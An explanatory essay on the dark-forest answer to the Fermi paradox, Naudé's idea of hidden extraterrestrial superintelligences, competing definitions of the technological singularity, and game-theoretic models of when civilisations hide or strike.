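# The Technological Singularity and the Godlike Intelligences of the Dark-Forest Argument

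## The dark-forest argument and the superintelligences it supposes

According to the dark-forest argument, civilisations in space have good reason to hide from one another, and perhaps to destroy any others they find, because they can't check a stranger's intentions and a weak stranger may become powerful very quickly. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 Chinese science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest*. Scholars have since taken up the argument as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of other civilisations. One of these scholars, the economist Wim Naudé, combines it with the idea that the oldest civilisations are now artificial intelligences far more capable than any human.

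The dark-forest argument's case for fearing a young civilisation relies on a *technological singularity*, a period when greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast or so strange that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. If machines can go from roughly human ability to something vastly greater within a few years, a harmless planet can become dangerous before its neighbours notice. That case is much weaker if machines cannot improve that quickly.

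### The Fermi paradox

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?", meaning other civilisations. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which is plenty of time for one to have turned up. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, collects some of the figures that make the question puzzling. Perhaps 22 per cent of Sun-like stars have an Earth-sized planet at a distance where liquid water can exist, and self-copying probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in some 500,000 years. Yet astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation, and this conflict between expectation and observation is called the Fermi paradox.

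The silence is a paradox only if there is good reason to expect other civilisations. Naudé estimates that if intelligent life arose on even one per cent of suitable planets, the universe would hold billions of civilisations. But the one per cent is an illustration, and with a single known case, nobody can say whether the true share is one in a hundred or one in a trillion trillion. More than seventy-five explanations of the silence have been proposed. For instance, life may be rare, or civilisations may die out early. The dark-forest explanation is that other civilisations exist and deliberately stay silent.

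### Liu Cixin's argument

Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* is the middle novel of a trilogy in which a technologically superior species, the Trisolarans, sets out to invade Earth. The novel's prologue (Liu, 2015) begins at a grave, where Ye Wenjie, a retired astrophysicist, runs into Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist. She suggests that he found a new discipline, "cosmic sociology". Nobody can survey alien societies or experiment on them, so he will have to work from axioms, as Euclid did. She gives him two. One is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the other is that civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She adds that he will also need two concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", but leaves without explaining either.

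Under the survival axiom, a civilisation ranks staying alive above everything else, so it will not accept even a small risk of extinction in return for trade, knowledge or company. The axiom about growth and matter gives two civilisations a motive for conflict even if neither is malicious, because if both keep expanding they will eventually want the same matter.

Survival and scarcity alone do not make a dark forest. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online article that formalises the argument, gives counterexamples. Two civilisations that put survival first and compete for finite matter can still cooperate if each can reliably verify the other's goodwill. They can also keep the peace if an outside power enforces treaties, if defence is so much easier than attack that a first strike nearly always fails, or if they can exchange messages quickly enough for each to respond to the other's bad behaviour.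 The axioms therefore give rivals a reason to worry, but to conclude that they will stay silent and kill, Liu also needs the two concepts that Ye Wenjie left unexplained.

The chain of suspicion rules out peace by mutual trust. Zhang (2024) describes the chain in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*. Civilisation A cannot tell whether civilisation B is benevolent or malicious, whether B thinks A is benevolent or malicious, or what B believes about A's opinion of B, and so on without end. A friendly message does not help, because a hostile civilisation would send the same one. Zhang compares this with the "security dilemma" in international relations, a less extreme problem in which each state arms for its own safety and so frightens the others into arming too.

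States on Earth can ease suspicion through inspectors, hotlines, spies and long experience of each other. Between the stars, *light lag*, the delay that the speed of light imposes on every signal, takes most of these remedies away. Communication with the Voyager 1 probe is a small example. Greenwood (2026), in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*, reports that on 18 November 2026 the probe became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. A light-day is the distance light travels in a day, about 25.9 billion kilometres (NASA, *Voyager 1*, 2026). At that distance, a command from Earth takes 24 hours to reach the probe, and the reply takes another 24.

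A question and its answer take at least twice as many years as there are light years between the two parties. For Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, that is about eight and a half years. Naudé cites an estimate of around 36 civilisations in the Milky Way capable of communicating. If they were spread evenly over a disc some 100,000 light years wide, they would be thousands of light years apart, and a single exchange would take longer than recorded history.

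Liu suspends the light-speed limit for his plot. The Trisolarans talk in real time with their collaborators on Earth through subatomic particles called sophons. No known physics allows this, so an argument about real civilisations cannot rely on it. Naudé suggests that advanced AIs might communicate by quantum entanglement, but entanglement alone cannot carry a message.

The remaining part of the argument is the technological explosion, a jump in a civilisation's capability that is fast compared with the time a message takes to travel between the stars and back. Without it, a strong civilisation that found a weak one could watch and wait. Suppose astronomers 200 light years away look at Earth in 2026. The light reaching them left in 1826, so they see a planet with steam engines and no electric telegraph, which threatens nobody. Anything they send, whether a greeting or a weapon, arrives in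 2226 at the earliest. They have to guess how we will have changed over those four centuries, and the first two took us from steam engines to Voyager. In Zhang's account, Luo Ji thinks the gaps in capability between civilisations are likely to be enormous and unpredictable.

Weak civilisations are dangerous in this argument because a technological explosion could suddenly make them powerful. Whether technology can advance that fast is an empirical question that no axiom can settle. *Dark Forest Theory* points out that treating a sudden gain in power as a threat also assumes that a civilisation which becomes able to destroy its neighbour becomes willing to do so.

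These premises lead to Liu's image of the universe as a dark forest, in which every civilisation is an armed hunter who moves silently and shoots whatever he finds, infant or demigod. In a line that readers have posted to Goodreads' *The Dark Forest Quotes*, the novel calls this "the explanation for the Fermi Paradox."

The argument's case for hiding has been more widely accepted than its case for striking first. Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, compares Liu's universe to Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live without a government, and ends with the milder rule that one should hide to avoid unknown risks. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, dispute the logic of striking first, arguing that the likely presence of many unseen civilisations may keep two that meet from destroying each other.

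### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Liu's axioms leave open where a technological explosion would come from. Naudé's answer is artificial intelligence, and following it takes some vocabulary.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts and design a bridge, learning whatever it needed to do so, could reasonably count as an AGI. A chess program does not, however well it plays, because it can do only one kind of intellectual work.

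A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Naudé takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. Such an intellect might surpass the best humans in physics, military planning and persuasion by as much as a good chess engine surpasses the world champion.

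*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which an AI system improves the systems, or the research, that produce its successors. Suppose an AI finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Its developers use the saved computing power to train a more capable successor, which looks for the next improvement. Progress speeds up if the successor finds one sooner than its predecessor did, but if the easy improvements are gone, the search may take longer and progress slows. Some people expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of machines designs a better one and the gains come ever faster.

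### Naudé's version

Naudé set out his argument in two discussion papers for the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, a German research institute. The earlier of them, Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in November 2022, and *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2023. With its steps separated, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, scales up until it yields a "seed AI", a system that can understand and modify itself and so practise recursive self-improvement.
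2. Past some threshold the improvement turns into an intelligence explosion, and a superintelligence appears. In the 2022 paper Naudé expects this to take a matter of weeks.
3. Within about forty years one superintelligence dominates the planet. Bostrom's term for such an arrangement is a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Much later, perhaps after millions of years, the singleton spreads through the galaxy.
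4. Earth is not special. Astronomers call this assumption the Copernican principle, and it implies that the same sequence can unfold on other worlds.
5. Some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilisation that humans encounter is therefore likely to be a superintelligence.
6. That superintelligence cannot be sure what a newcomer intends or how powerful the newcomer will become. By the reasoning of the dark forest it hides, and it strikes at newcomers it detects. If it notices Earth, Earth is in danger.

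In this argument, AI makes the old civilisations formidable. It also gives them a reason to fear the young ones, since a planet with primitive computers today might house a superintelligence before a reply could cross the distance between them. These two roles are in some tension, because the more powerful an old superintelligence is, the less obvious it is that a newcomer could ever catch up with it.

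The claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the singleton are forecasts, and Naudé labels them as such. He reports one estimate that AGI will arrive around 2061 and another that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and he repeats other researchers' warning that nobody has proved to be an expert at predicting such dates. He also wrote in 2022 that AI was "nowhere near an AGI". That judgement may be out of date, since he made it four years ago, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was among the most advanced systems he could consult.

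Other steps in the argument are not well enough supported. The inference to other worlds generalises from Earth alone, and Earth has not yet been through the sequence itself. Naudé also says that an old superintelligence will "of course" be able to destroy whatever it detects from afar. His example, borrowed from a post on an internet forum, is a broadcast "killer code", either a program that infects whoever downloads it or instructions for building a disguised bomb. The example is clever because a signal takes few resources to send and nothing travels faster, but the code works only on listeners who run or build what a stranger has sent them.

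Naudé himself questions whether superintelligences would see rivals as threats, since they would not share the evolutionary history that led humans to do so. He cites researchers who think superintelligences might prefer to collaborate or avoid each other. He also gives a separate argument for the danger, in which civilisations race to colonise the galaxy before others take its resources. This argument assumes that civilisations want to expand, but not that they suspect each other.

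In the 2022 paper he concluded that a singularity and existential risk from AI are "still science fiction", because the AI of the day worked only in narrow and well-defined settings and so posed little threat of a sudden take-off. He warned, in a phrase from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that his own pages on the far future might be "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". But three months later he wrote that the hypotheses behind his thought experiment, including that AGI is possible, rest "not on science fiction" but on the best current speculations in a growing scientific literature.

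The two statements are just about compatible, since an idea published in an academic journal can still be speculation. But the change of tone does not reflect new evidence. The dark-forest passages are nearly identical in both papers, and the later account of AI's path is largely a shorter version of the earlier one. Naudé ends the 2023 paper by acknowledging that his hypotheses may be wrong.

Any of the six steps might fail, but he still draws practical advice from them. He says humanity should speed up its own development of AI as a precaution, keep its economy growing, put more effort into solving the Fermi paradox, and perhaps maintain radio silence in the meantime.

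### A working sense of "godlike"

Writers often call such intelligences godlike, but they use the word loosely. Liu's hunter may come across a demigod. Naudé's 2022 paper includes a journalist's description of an imagined "godlike form of artificial intelligence" that brings people back from the dead to torture them. A literal god might know everything and be able to do anything, and no argument about computers could establish that an intelligence has such powers.

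The dark-forest argument requires much less. For its purposes, a *godlike intelligence* can be defined as a superintelligence able to find, outwit and destroy a civilisation like ours across interstellar distances. Finding us means detecting our planet and its inhabitants from light years away. Outwitting us means defeating our attempts to hide, defend ourselves or hit back, and destroying us means getting something lethal to us, even if it is only a message. Such an intelligence still needs energy and matter, is still subject to light lag, and can be wrong about a planet it sees as it was centuries ago.

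Superintelligence alone does not meet the definition, because a machine that outthinks every human but has no telescopes, transmitters or spacecraft is no danger to a planet 100 light years away. Superintelligence may not be necessary to destroy a civilisation like ours either, since ordinary minds might manage it after a million years of engineering.

Two questions remain. How much power must a civilisation be able to gain, and how quickly, before its neighbours have reason to hide or strike? And could self-improving AI plausibly give a civilisation that much power that quickly?

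## What "technological singularity" means

Both questions depend on what counts as a technological singularity, and the term covers four ideas that are easily confused. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. For instance, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in the historical use of the word, the function is the rate of progress. Taken literally, that would mean progress becomes infinitely fast on a particular date, which none of the four people who shaped the idea claimed.

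### Accelerating change

The oldest of the four ideas comes from one sentence in a memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

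Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is his friend Ulam's summary of an undated conversation. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the memoir "in haste", though he expected to have time for changes. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of approaching infinity or any other limit. Both men certainly knew this, but nothing shows they had it in mind.

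Von Neumann's remark would be true if technology kept speeding up until some basic arrangement of human life, such as work or government, could not survive in a recognisable form. It does not mention thinking machines, and the outcome need not be an advance, so a nuclear war would qualify. Ulam says that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. A civilisation that had wiped itself out would have reached a singularity in this sense, but it would pose no threat to its neighbours.

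### The intelligence explosion

The idea came to include thinking machines a few years later, when the British statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is slightly stricter than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in nearly every field. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

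*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing's earlier suggestion, from 1951, that thinking machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

Good doesn't say how fast the explosion would be, though people often imagine it taking weeks or days. The closest he comes is to say it is "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That suggests a short step from AGI to superintelligence, but not how long each later generation would take. The modern sense of "intelligence explosion", in which the gains come ever faster, is therefore stronger than the 1965 text. Each machine could design a better successor even as the improvements became smaller and took longer to find.

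An observer could check whether such an explosion was happening by looking at who designs the machines. It would require a machine better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, followed by a series of improved successors designed by machines. AI tools that help human engineers would not be enough. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. His claim about what would happen once such a machine existed is separate from that forecast and could still be right.

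### The limit on prediction

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for a limit on what we can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) calls it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers were the first to run into this limit. They could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation from the present soon led to something they could not imagine.

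In Vinge's account, greater-than-human intelligence causes the singularity, and AI is only one way to get it. He also lists large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. More speed might not make a weakly superhuman mind strongly superhuman. He asks whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

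His definition has two parts that he doesn't quite separate. In one place he says the essence of the Singularity is superhumanity, and in another that it is an "intellectual runaway". The two would probably arrive together, though not necessarily.

Vinge described what would count as evidence against his prediction. If machine minds were impossible, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. We would have very powerful machines and a golden age, but progress would end. The automation of increasingly high-level jobs would be among the signs in his favour. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he named has about four years left.

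The limit on prediction is harder to test. Forecasts often fail, and nobody in 1826 foresaw Voyager 1. To support Vinge, forecasts would have to start failing in a new way, because greater-than-human minds had taken over making progress. Even then, we might be able to predict a good deal. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Vinge himself predicts that post-human minds will communicate far faster than speech allows and will copy and merge parts of themselves.

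### Accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has done more than anyone to popularize the singularity, bases his version on the exponential growth of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress is exponential because each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any one technology eventually runs out of room for improvement, but he expects another to take over. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, in a series that began with the machines used in the 1890 US census.

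The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. With a and b as constants:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, as e^(ct), the equation becomes dW/dt = ab·e^(ct)·W, and its solution is a "double exponential":

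W = W₀ · exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

Kurzweil prints a slightly different formula for this last step, with t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than his own assumptions imply. W is finite at every date in both versions. Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the feedback were stronger.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He accepts that growth rates stay finite throughout, and says the change looks like a rupture only to people whose brains have not been enhanced. He also rejects the idea that we cannot see past the Singularity, maintaining in his 2001 essay that we can already "make meaningful statements" about life after it.

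Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, emphasizes merging with machines. It describes people adding layers of virtual neurons to their brains through the cloud, and says that "singularity" is a metaphor for a shift we cannot comprehend with our present intelligence. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* notes that many futurists instead use the term for the moment when AI can direct its own growth. The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". This complaint has some merit, since a growth rate, a merger and a failure of comprehension are different things and could happen at different times.

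By Kurzweil's own figures, the computing power a dollar buys has kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has not shortened. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and that this growth was itself speeding up. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book came out, and that the doubling time was about sixteen months, up from about a year in 2005. The formula in the 2001 essay matches twentieth-century computers, but carried forward it gives a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times what he reported.

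Even a perfect record would not prove that anyone had built a superintelligence. Kurzweil himself says that human-level machine intelligence requires the right software as well as enough hardware.

### Hard cases

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, growth is a rate, and a singularity is a period of history. Kurzweil dates them separately. He expects human-level AI by 2029, and the publisher's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer* puts superintelligence in the 2030s and the Singularity in 2045. A superintelligence would change very little if its owners used it only for trivial tasks. Fast growth can also be quite ordinary. Anyone with early figures for the internet's growth could have predicted the later ones. According to Kurzweil, it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later.

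The most useful definition for the dark-forest argument is the general one, which is close to Vinge's. Under this definition, a technological singularity happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives change that can no longer be predicted from earlier trends. Four imaginary cases show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Case | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Limit on prediction | Accelerating returns |
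|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth for ever | At no particular date | No | No | Eventually |
| Superintelligence reached over two centuries | Only if ways of life break down | Yes, if machines design their successors | Superhuman minds, but no runaway | Too slow |
| A sudden jump that stops just above human level | Probably | No | Superhuman minds, but the runaway stops | Doubtful |
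| Human-designed progress that nobody can follow | Possibly | No | No | Only if it is fast enough |

Steady exponential growth has no special moment. If an economy doubles every twenty years, it grows by the same proportion in the next twenty years as in the last twenty, and a forecaster can keep using the same curve. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" where the growth becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. Steady exponential growth can still meet his definition of a singularity, which requires only that change become very fast by the standards of unenhanced people.

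Suppose instead that machines overtake the best humans gradually between 2050 and 2250, each generation designing a slightly better one. This fits Good's definition, which specifies no speed. But people would have time to revise their laws and forecasts, so there might never be a singularity in the general sense. Astronomers 200 light years away, however, would wait four centuries for an answer to any question. The planet could have no superintelligence when they sent the question and be ruled by one when it replied.

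A sudden jump could well have the opposite result, a singularity without an intelligence explosion. If AI went from mediocre to slightly better than the best humans in a month and then stopped improving, no machine would far surpass us, so there would be no intelligence explosion. But a limit on how clever each machine is would not limit how many machines there are or how fast they run. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times cleverer and faster than today's, doing a millennium's work in a year. Speed and numbers alone might achieve a good part of that.

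We may long have had progress that nobody can follow. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that nobody could still know more than a third of pure mathematics except superficially. Humans had produced all of that mathematics, so if losing track of progress were enough for a singularity, it would have happened by the 1950s without any superhuman minds. Vinge excludes such cases, saying that without such minds we would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

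### Passing beyond a singularity

In his version of the dark-forest argument, Naudé supposes that the oldest civilisations went through a technological singularity long ago. There is no agreed test for whether a civilisation has done so. One possible criterion is that research no longer needs the founders, the species that built the first thinking machines. Technology would then keep improving even if all the founders slept for a century. Good had something like this in mind when he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

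Another criterion is that the founders can't predict what their successors will do. Vinge quotes with approval the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as a mind that has outgrown our ability to comprehend it. But a mind we can't comprehend may still be unable to hurt us, so the dark-forest argument depends on a different sense of "godlike".

The criterion also causes trouble for the argument, because if we cannot predict how such minds behave, we have no grounds for saying that they hide and strike. Naudé expects superintelligences in hiding, but Kurzweil concluded in 2001 that we are probably alone. He argued that a civilisation with computers would need only a few centuries to fill its surroundings with intelligence, and would then spread outwards at close to the speed of light, yet we see no sign of this. He granted that an advanced civilisation could hide from us if it wanted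 to, but thought it odd that millions of them should all make the same choice. A defender of the dark forest can reply that we need to predict only that whatever has lasted a long time tends to protect itself. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether such a mind would protect itself by hiding, by attacking or by spreading so widely that nothing could destroy it.

The remaining candidate is *technological maturity*, the state of a civilisation that has developed nearly every capability physics allows. The closest thing in these texts is the last of Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution, in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. A mature civilisation has almost nothing left to invent, so its technology has stopped changing. Outsiders who knew enough physics could work out roughly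 what it could do, even if they didn't know what it wanted.

A civilisation can meet any one of these criteria without the others. It might hand all its research to machines that work slowly, publish their plans and stick to them. The founders would then be unnecessary but not surprised, and maturity could still be a million years away. Or its machines might baffle the founders but still depend on them to run the mines and chip factories. Biological engineers might also reach maturity through a million years of work, without building a superintelligence or going through a singularity. If the founders merge with their machines, as Kurzweil expects us to, they become the superintelligence themselves, so the tests about founders apply only to those who chose not to merge.

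Technological maturity matters most to anyone worried about a godlike intelligence. A mature civilisation would have the best telescopes and weapons that physics permits, although it might be able to destroy us long before it reached that stage. An intelligence explosion doesn't guarantee this reach. A year after one, a planet's machines might no longer need their founders, and might be incomprehensible to them, yet be unable to harm anyone outside their own solar system.

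## How fast and how powerful the argument needs a civilisation to become

The dark-forest argument needs two kinds of civilisation. One is an old hunter that can find and destroy a distant planet, though it may have taken millions of years to learn how. The other is a young neighbour that could become dangerous before anyone has time to check on it. Only the young neighbour has to develop quickly compared with light lag, the time light takes to travel between them.

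A technological singularity therefore matters to the argument mainly because a weak civilisation might be about to go through one. It matters much less whether the strong civilisations ever did.

### The old hunter

A typical hunter has probably had far more time than it needs to become powerful through ordinary industrial growth. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. Humanity's power use is rising by about 1% a year, and Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, calculate that at this rate it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years. A civilisation that grew a thousand times more slowly would take about three million years.

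The weapon could be fairly simple too, because anything that travels between the stars in a reasonable time carries enormous energy. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne moving at half the speed of light hits with the force of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the world's nuclear stockpile. Daedalus, an uncrewed starship that British engineers designed on paper in the 1970s, would hit with the force of 145 billion tonnes. A telescope as sensitive as Hubble might give at most a day's warning of it.

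One Daedalus probe would devastate a planet but probably not kill all its inhabitants. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs released over a hundred times more energy, using Reiss and Feng's rough figure of 10²³ joules for the impact. To be sure of killing everyone, an attacker would need many such probes or much heavier ones, and still more if the inhabitants had settled elsewhere in their solar system. Given enough time, a large industry could build them without a godlike intelligence in charge. Superintelligence would help more with finding the target and outwitting it.

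### The young neighbour

How fast the young neighbour has to develop depends on how far away the hunter is. At 200 light years, a hunter's picture of the planet is at least 400 years out of date when its weapon lands. Korhonen estimates that neighbours would typically be 200 light years apart if a million civilisations, a very optimistic number, were spaced evenly through the galaxy. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay rises to almost 900 years. A weapon that crosses 200 light years at a tenth of the speed of light lands 2,200 years after the light that prompted the attack left the planet.

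The same growth can therefore look like an explosion to one observer and a gradual change to another. Suppose a planet takes 300 years to get from steam engines to starships. A hunter 200 light years away could easily miss the whole transition. A hunter as close as Proxima Centauri is to us could ask about 35 questions in that time, waiting for each answer before asking the next.

Reiss and Feng point out that humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes in about 10,000 years. A message and its reply would take longer than that between planets more than 5,000 light years apart, and the Milky Way is about 87,000 light years across. Over most of the galaxy, then, the technological explosion in the argument doesn't require AI, but self-improving machines matter most when civilisations are close together.

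Reiss and Feng also imagine hunters living aboard ships that travel so close to the speed of light that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside. Everyone else would seem fast to them, and a crew heading for Earth would watch the whole history of our civilisation in less than a year. Hitting a 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the dinosaur-killing impact, so a planet able to launch a probe like Voyager would already be dangerous to them. Such travellers would have a strong reason to hide, but this reason applies only to civilisations that choose to live that way, and they could reduce the danger by steering an unpredictable course.

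### When hiding and striking are the safer choices

In *Dark Forest Theory*, which appeared in April 2026 and which its author revised that September, Changkun Ou works out how much a possible explosion should worry a hunter. Let p be the chance that a stranger is hostile now. Let γ be the chance that a stranger who is not hostile turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check. The total chance that the stranger is a threat, π, is then:

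π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ)

The brackets give the chance that the stranger is not hostile now and the chance that it stays harmless, and their product is the chance that there is nothing to fear. If p is 0.05, π is also 0.05 when no explosion is possible, but it rises to 0.525 when γ is 0.5.

Hiding is sensible under weak conditions. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of detection by one percentage point, and detection raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Broadcasting then adds one chance in 10,000 of extinction. Hiding is the better choice if extinction is more than 10,000 times as bad as the drawbacks of hiding, including the loss of any benefits from friendly contact. Under Liu's survival axiom, extinction is far worse than that. The model assumes only that some civilisations are hostile and that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find. Both can be true when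 γ is zero, so the case for silence does not depend on a singularity.

Striking needs more. In the model, two civilisations have located each other, and a strike by either succeeds with probability q. Let r be the chance that the other side strikes. A civilisation that waits dies with probability rq. A civilisation that strikes fails with probability 1 − q, and the survivors then hit back and succeed with probability q, so it dies with probability (1 − q)q. If the strike itself costs next to nothing compared with extinction, striking is better when:

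r > 1 − q

If both sides expect the other to wait, both may wait, and if both expect a strike, both may strike. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky for anyone who tries it alone. A cautious player who has no idea what the other will do can assume even odds. A stranger who is a threat strikes anyway, and one who is not strikes half the time, so r is π + (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2. Substituting that into the condition above gives the result that striking is the safer choice only if:

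q > (1 − π)/2

The table applies this to a stranger with a 5% chance of being hostile now. Its last column gives the point at which peace becomes impossible. At that point π alone exceeds 1 − q, so a civilisation would strike even if it knew that every harmless stranger would wait.

| Chance of a dangerous explosion (γ) | Total threat (π) | Striking is safer if q is above | Peace is impossible if q is above |
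|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.43 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.24 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

If there is no chance of an explosion, a hunter's weapon must work nearly half the time for striking to be safer than not striking. A 50% chance of an explosion lowers that threshold to a quarter of the time.

The chain of suspicion matters less here than in the novel. Ou first claimed that the endless guessing about the other side's beliefs always drives fear to certainty, but withdrew the claim in the September revision. If civilisations are all alike, the chain stops at once unless π is already above 1 − q.

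Surprise matters as well as speed. Ou shows that γ is at most σ²/c², where σ measures how far a planet's progress tends to stray from the forecast, and c is the gap between the forecast and the lethal level, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a hunter expects that, by the time it can check on its neighbour, the neighbour will be a thousand times too weak to hurt it. If such forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about three, γ is at most 3%, but if they are typically wrong by a factor of twenty, it could be as high as 19%. A planet whose forecast already exceeds the lethal level is different, since it is likely to become dangerous however smoothly it grows.

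### Being able and being willing

The formula for π assumes that every civilisation able to destroy its neighbour will want to, as Ou acknowledges. If only one in twenty of the civilisations that become able also become willing, then with γ at 0.5, π falls from 0.525 to about 0.07. Striking is then safer only if q is above 0.46, which is close to the 0.475 that applies when no explosion is possible. A newly powerful civilisation might also strike out of fear, but the model accounts for that separately, through the chance that a harmless stranger strikes.

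Research on human wars also suggests that growing power is not enough by itself to provoke an attack. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) summarises work by Robert Powell and Colin Krainin in which a declining state attacks a rising one only if the shift in power in each period is larger than what the two sides would save by staying at peace. If power shifts more slowly, the two sides can still reach a bargain. Between stars, a round of bargaining takes at least as long as a message and its reply, so a shift that diplomats on Earth could manage easily might be too fast.

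*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates a strong civilisation deciding whether to attack a weaker one that might overtake it. When attacking had no downside, moral or otherwise, the strong civilisation always attacked. It never attacked, even if it was sure to fall behind, when both sides somewhat disliked killing, each knew this about the other, and the strong side expected its rival to act rationally. But when each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish, the strong one attacked in 14% to 23% of the runs in which it was most confident of being overtaken. The margin of error was about 25 percentage points, so the exact rates mean little.

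In this simulation, a strong civilisation that disliked killing and faced a rational rival would attack only if it might fall behind and was also unsure of the rival's intentions. However, Kuusela and Roy left out light lag and assumed that an attack always destroys a weaker target. Light lag would increase the doubt, while imperfect weapons would give the civilisation more reason to hold back.

In Ou's simulation, civilisations grow, learn from the strikes they see, and occasionally undergo explosions, which are fivefold jumps in capability. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, but only 1% of their equals. Overall, they struck about 36% of the civilisations they found. Without explosions they still struck 18%, because hitting a much weaker target took almost no resources. When Ou made a strike take a hundred times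 more resources, the share they struck fell to 1%.

In a separate simulation, however, where successful strategies spread from one generation to the next, striking almost died out in conditions where the formula recommends it. The formula assumes that two civilisations have found each other, but most victims in the simulation had not yet noticed their attacker and posed no immediate danger. Ou calls both simulations illustrations, and they are too simple to be evidence about the real universe.

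### Catching up with a stronger civilisation

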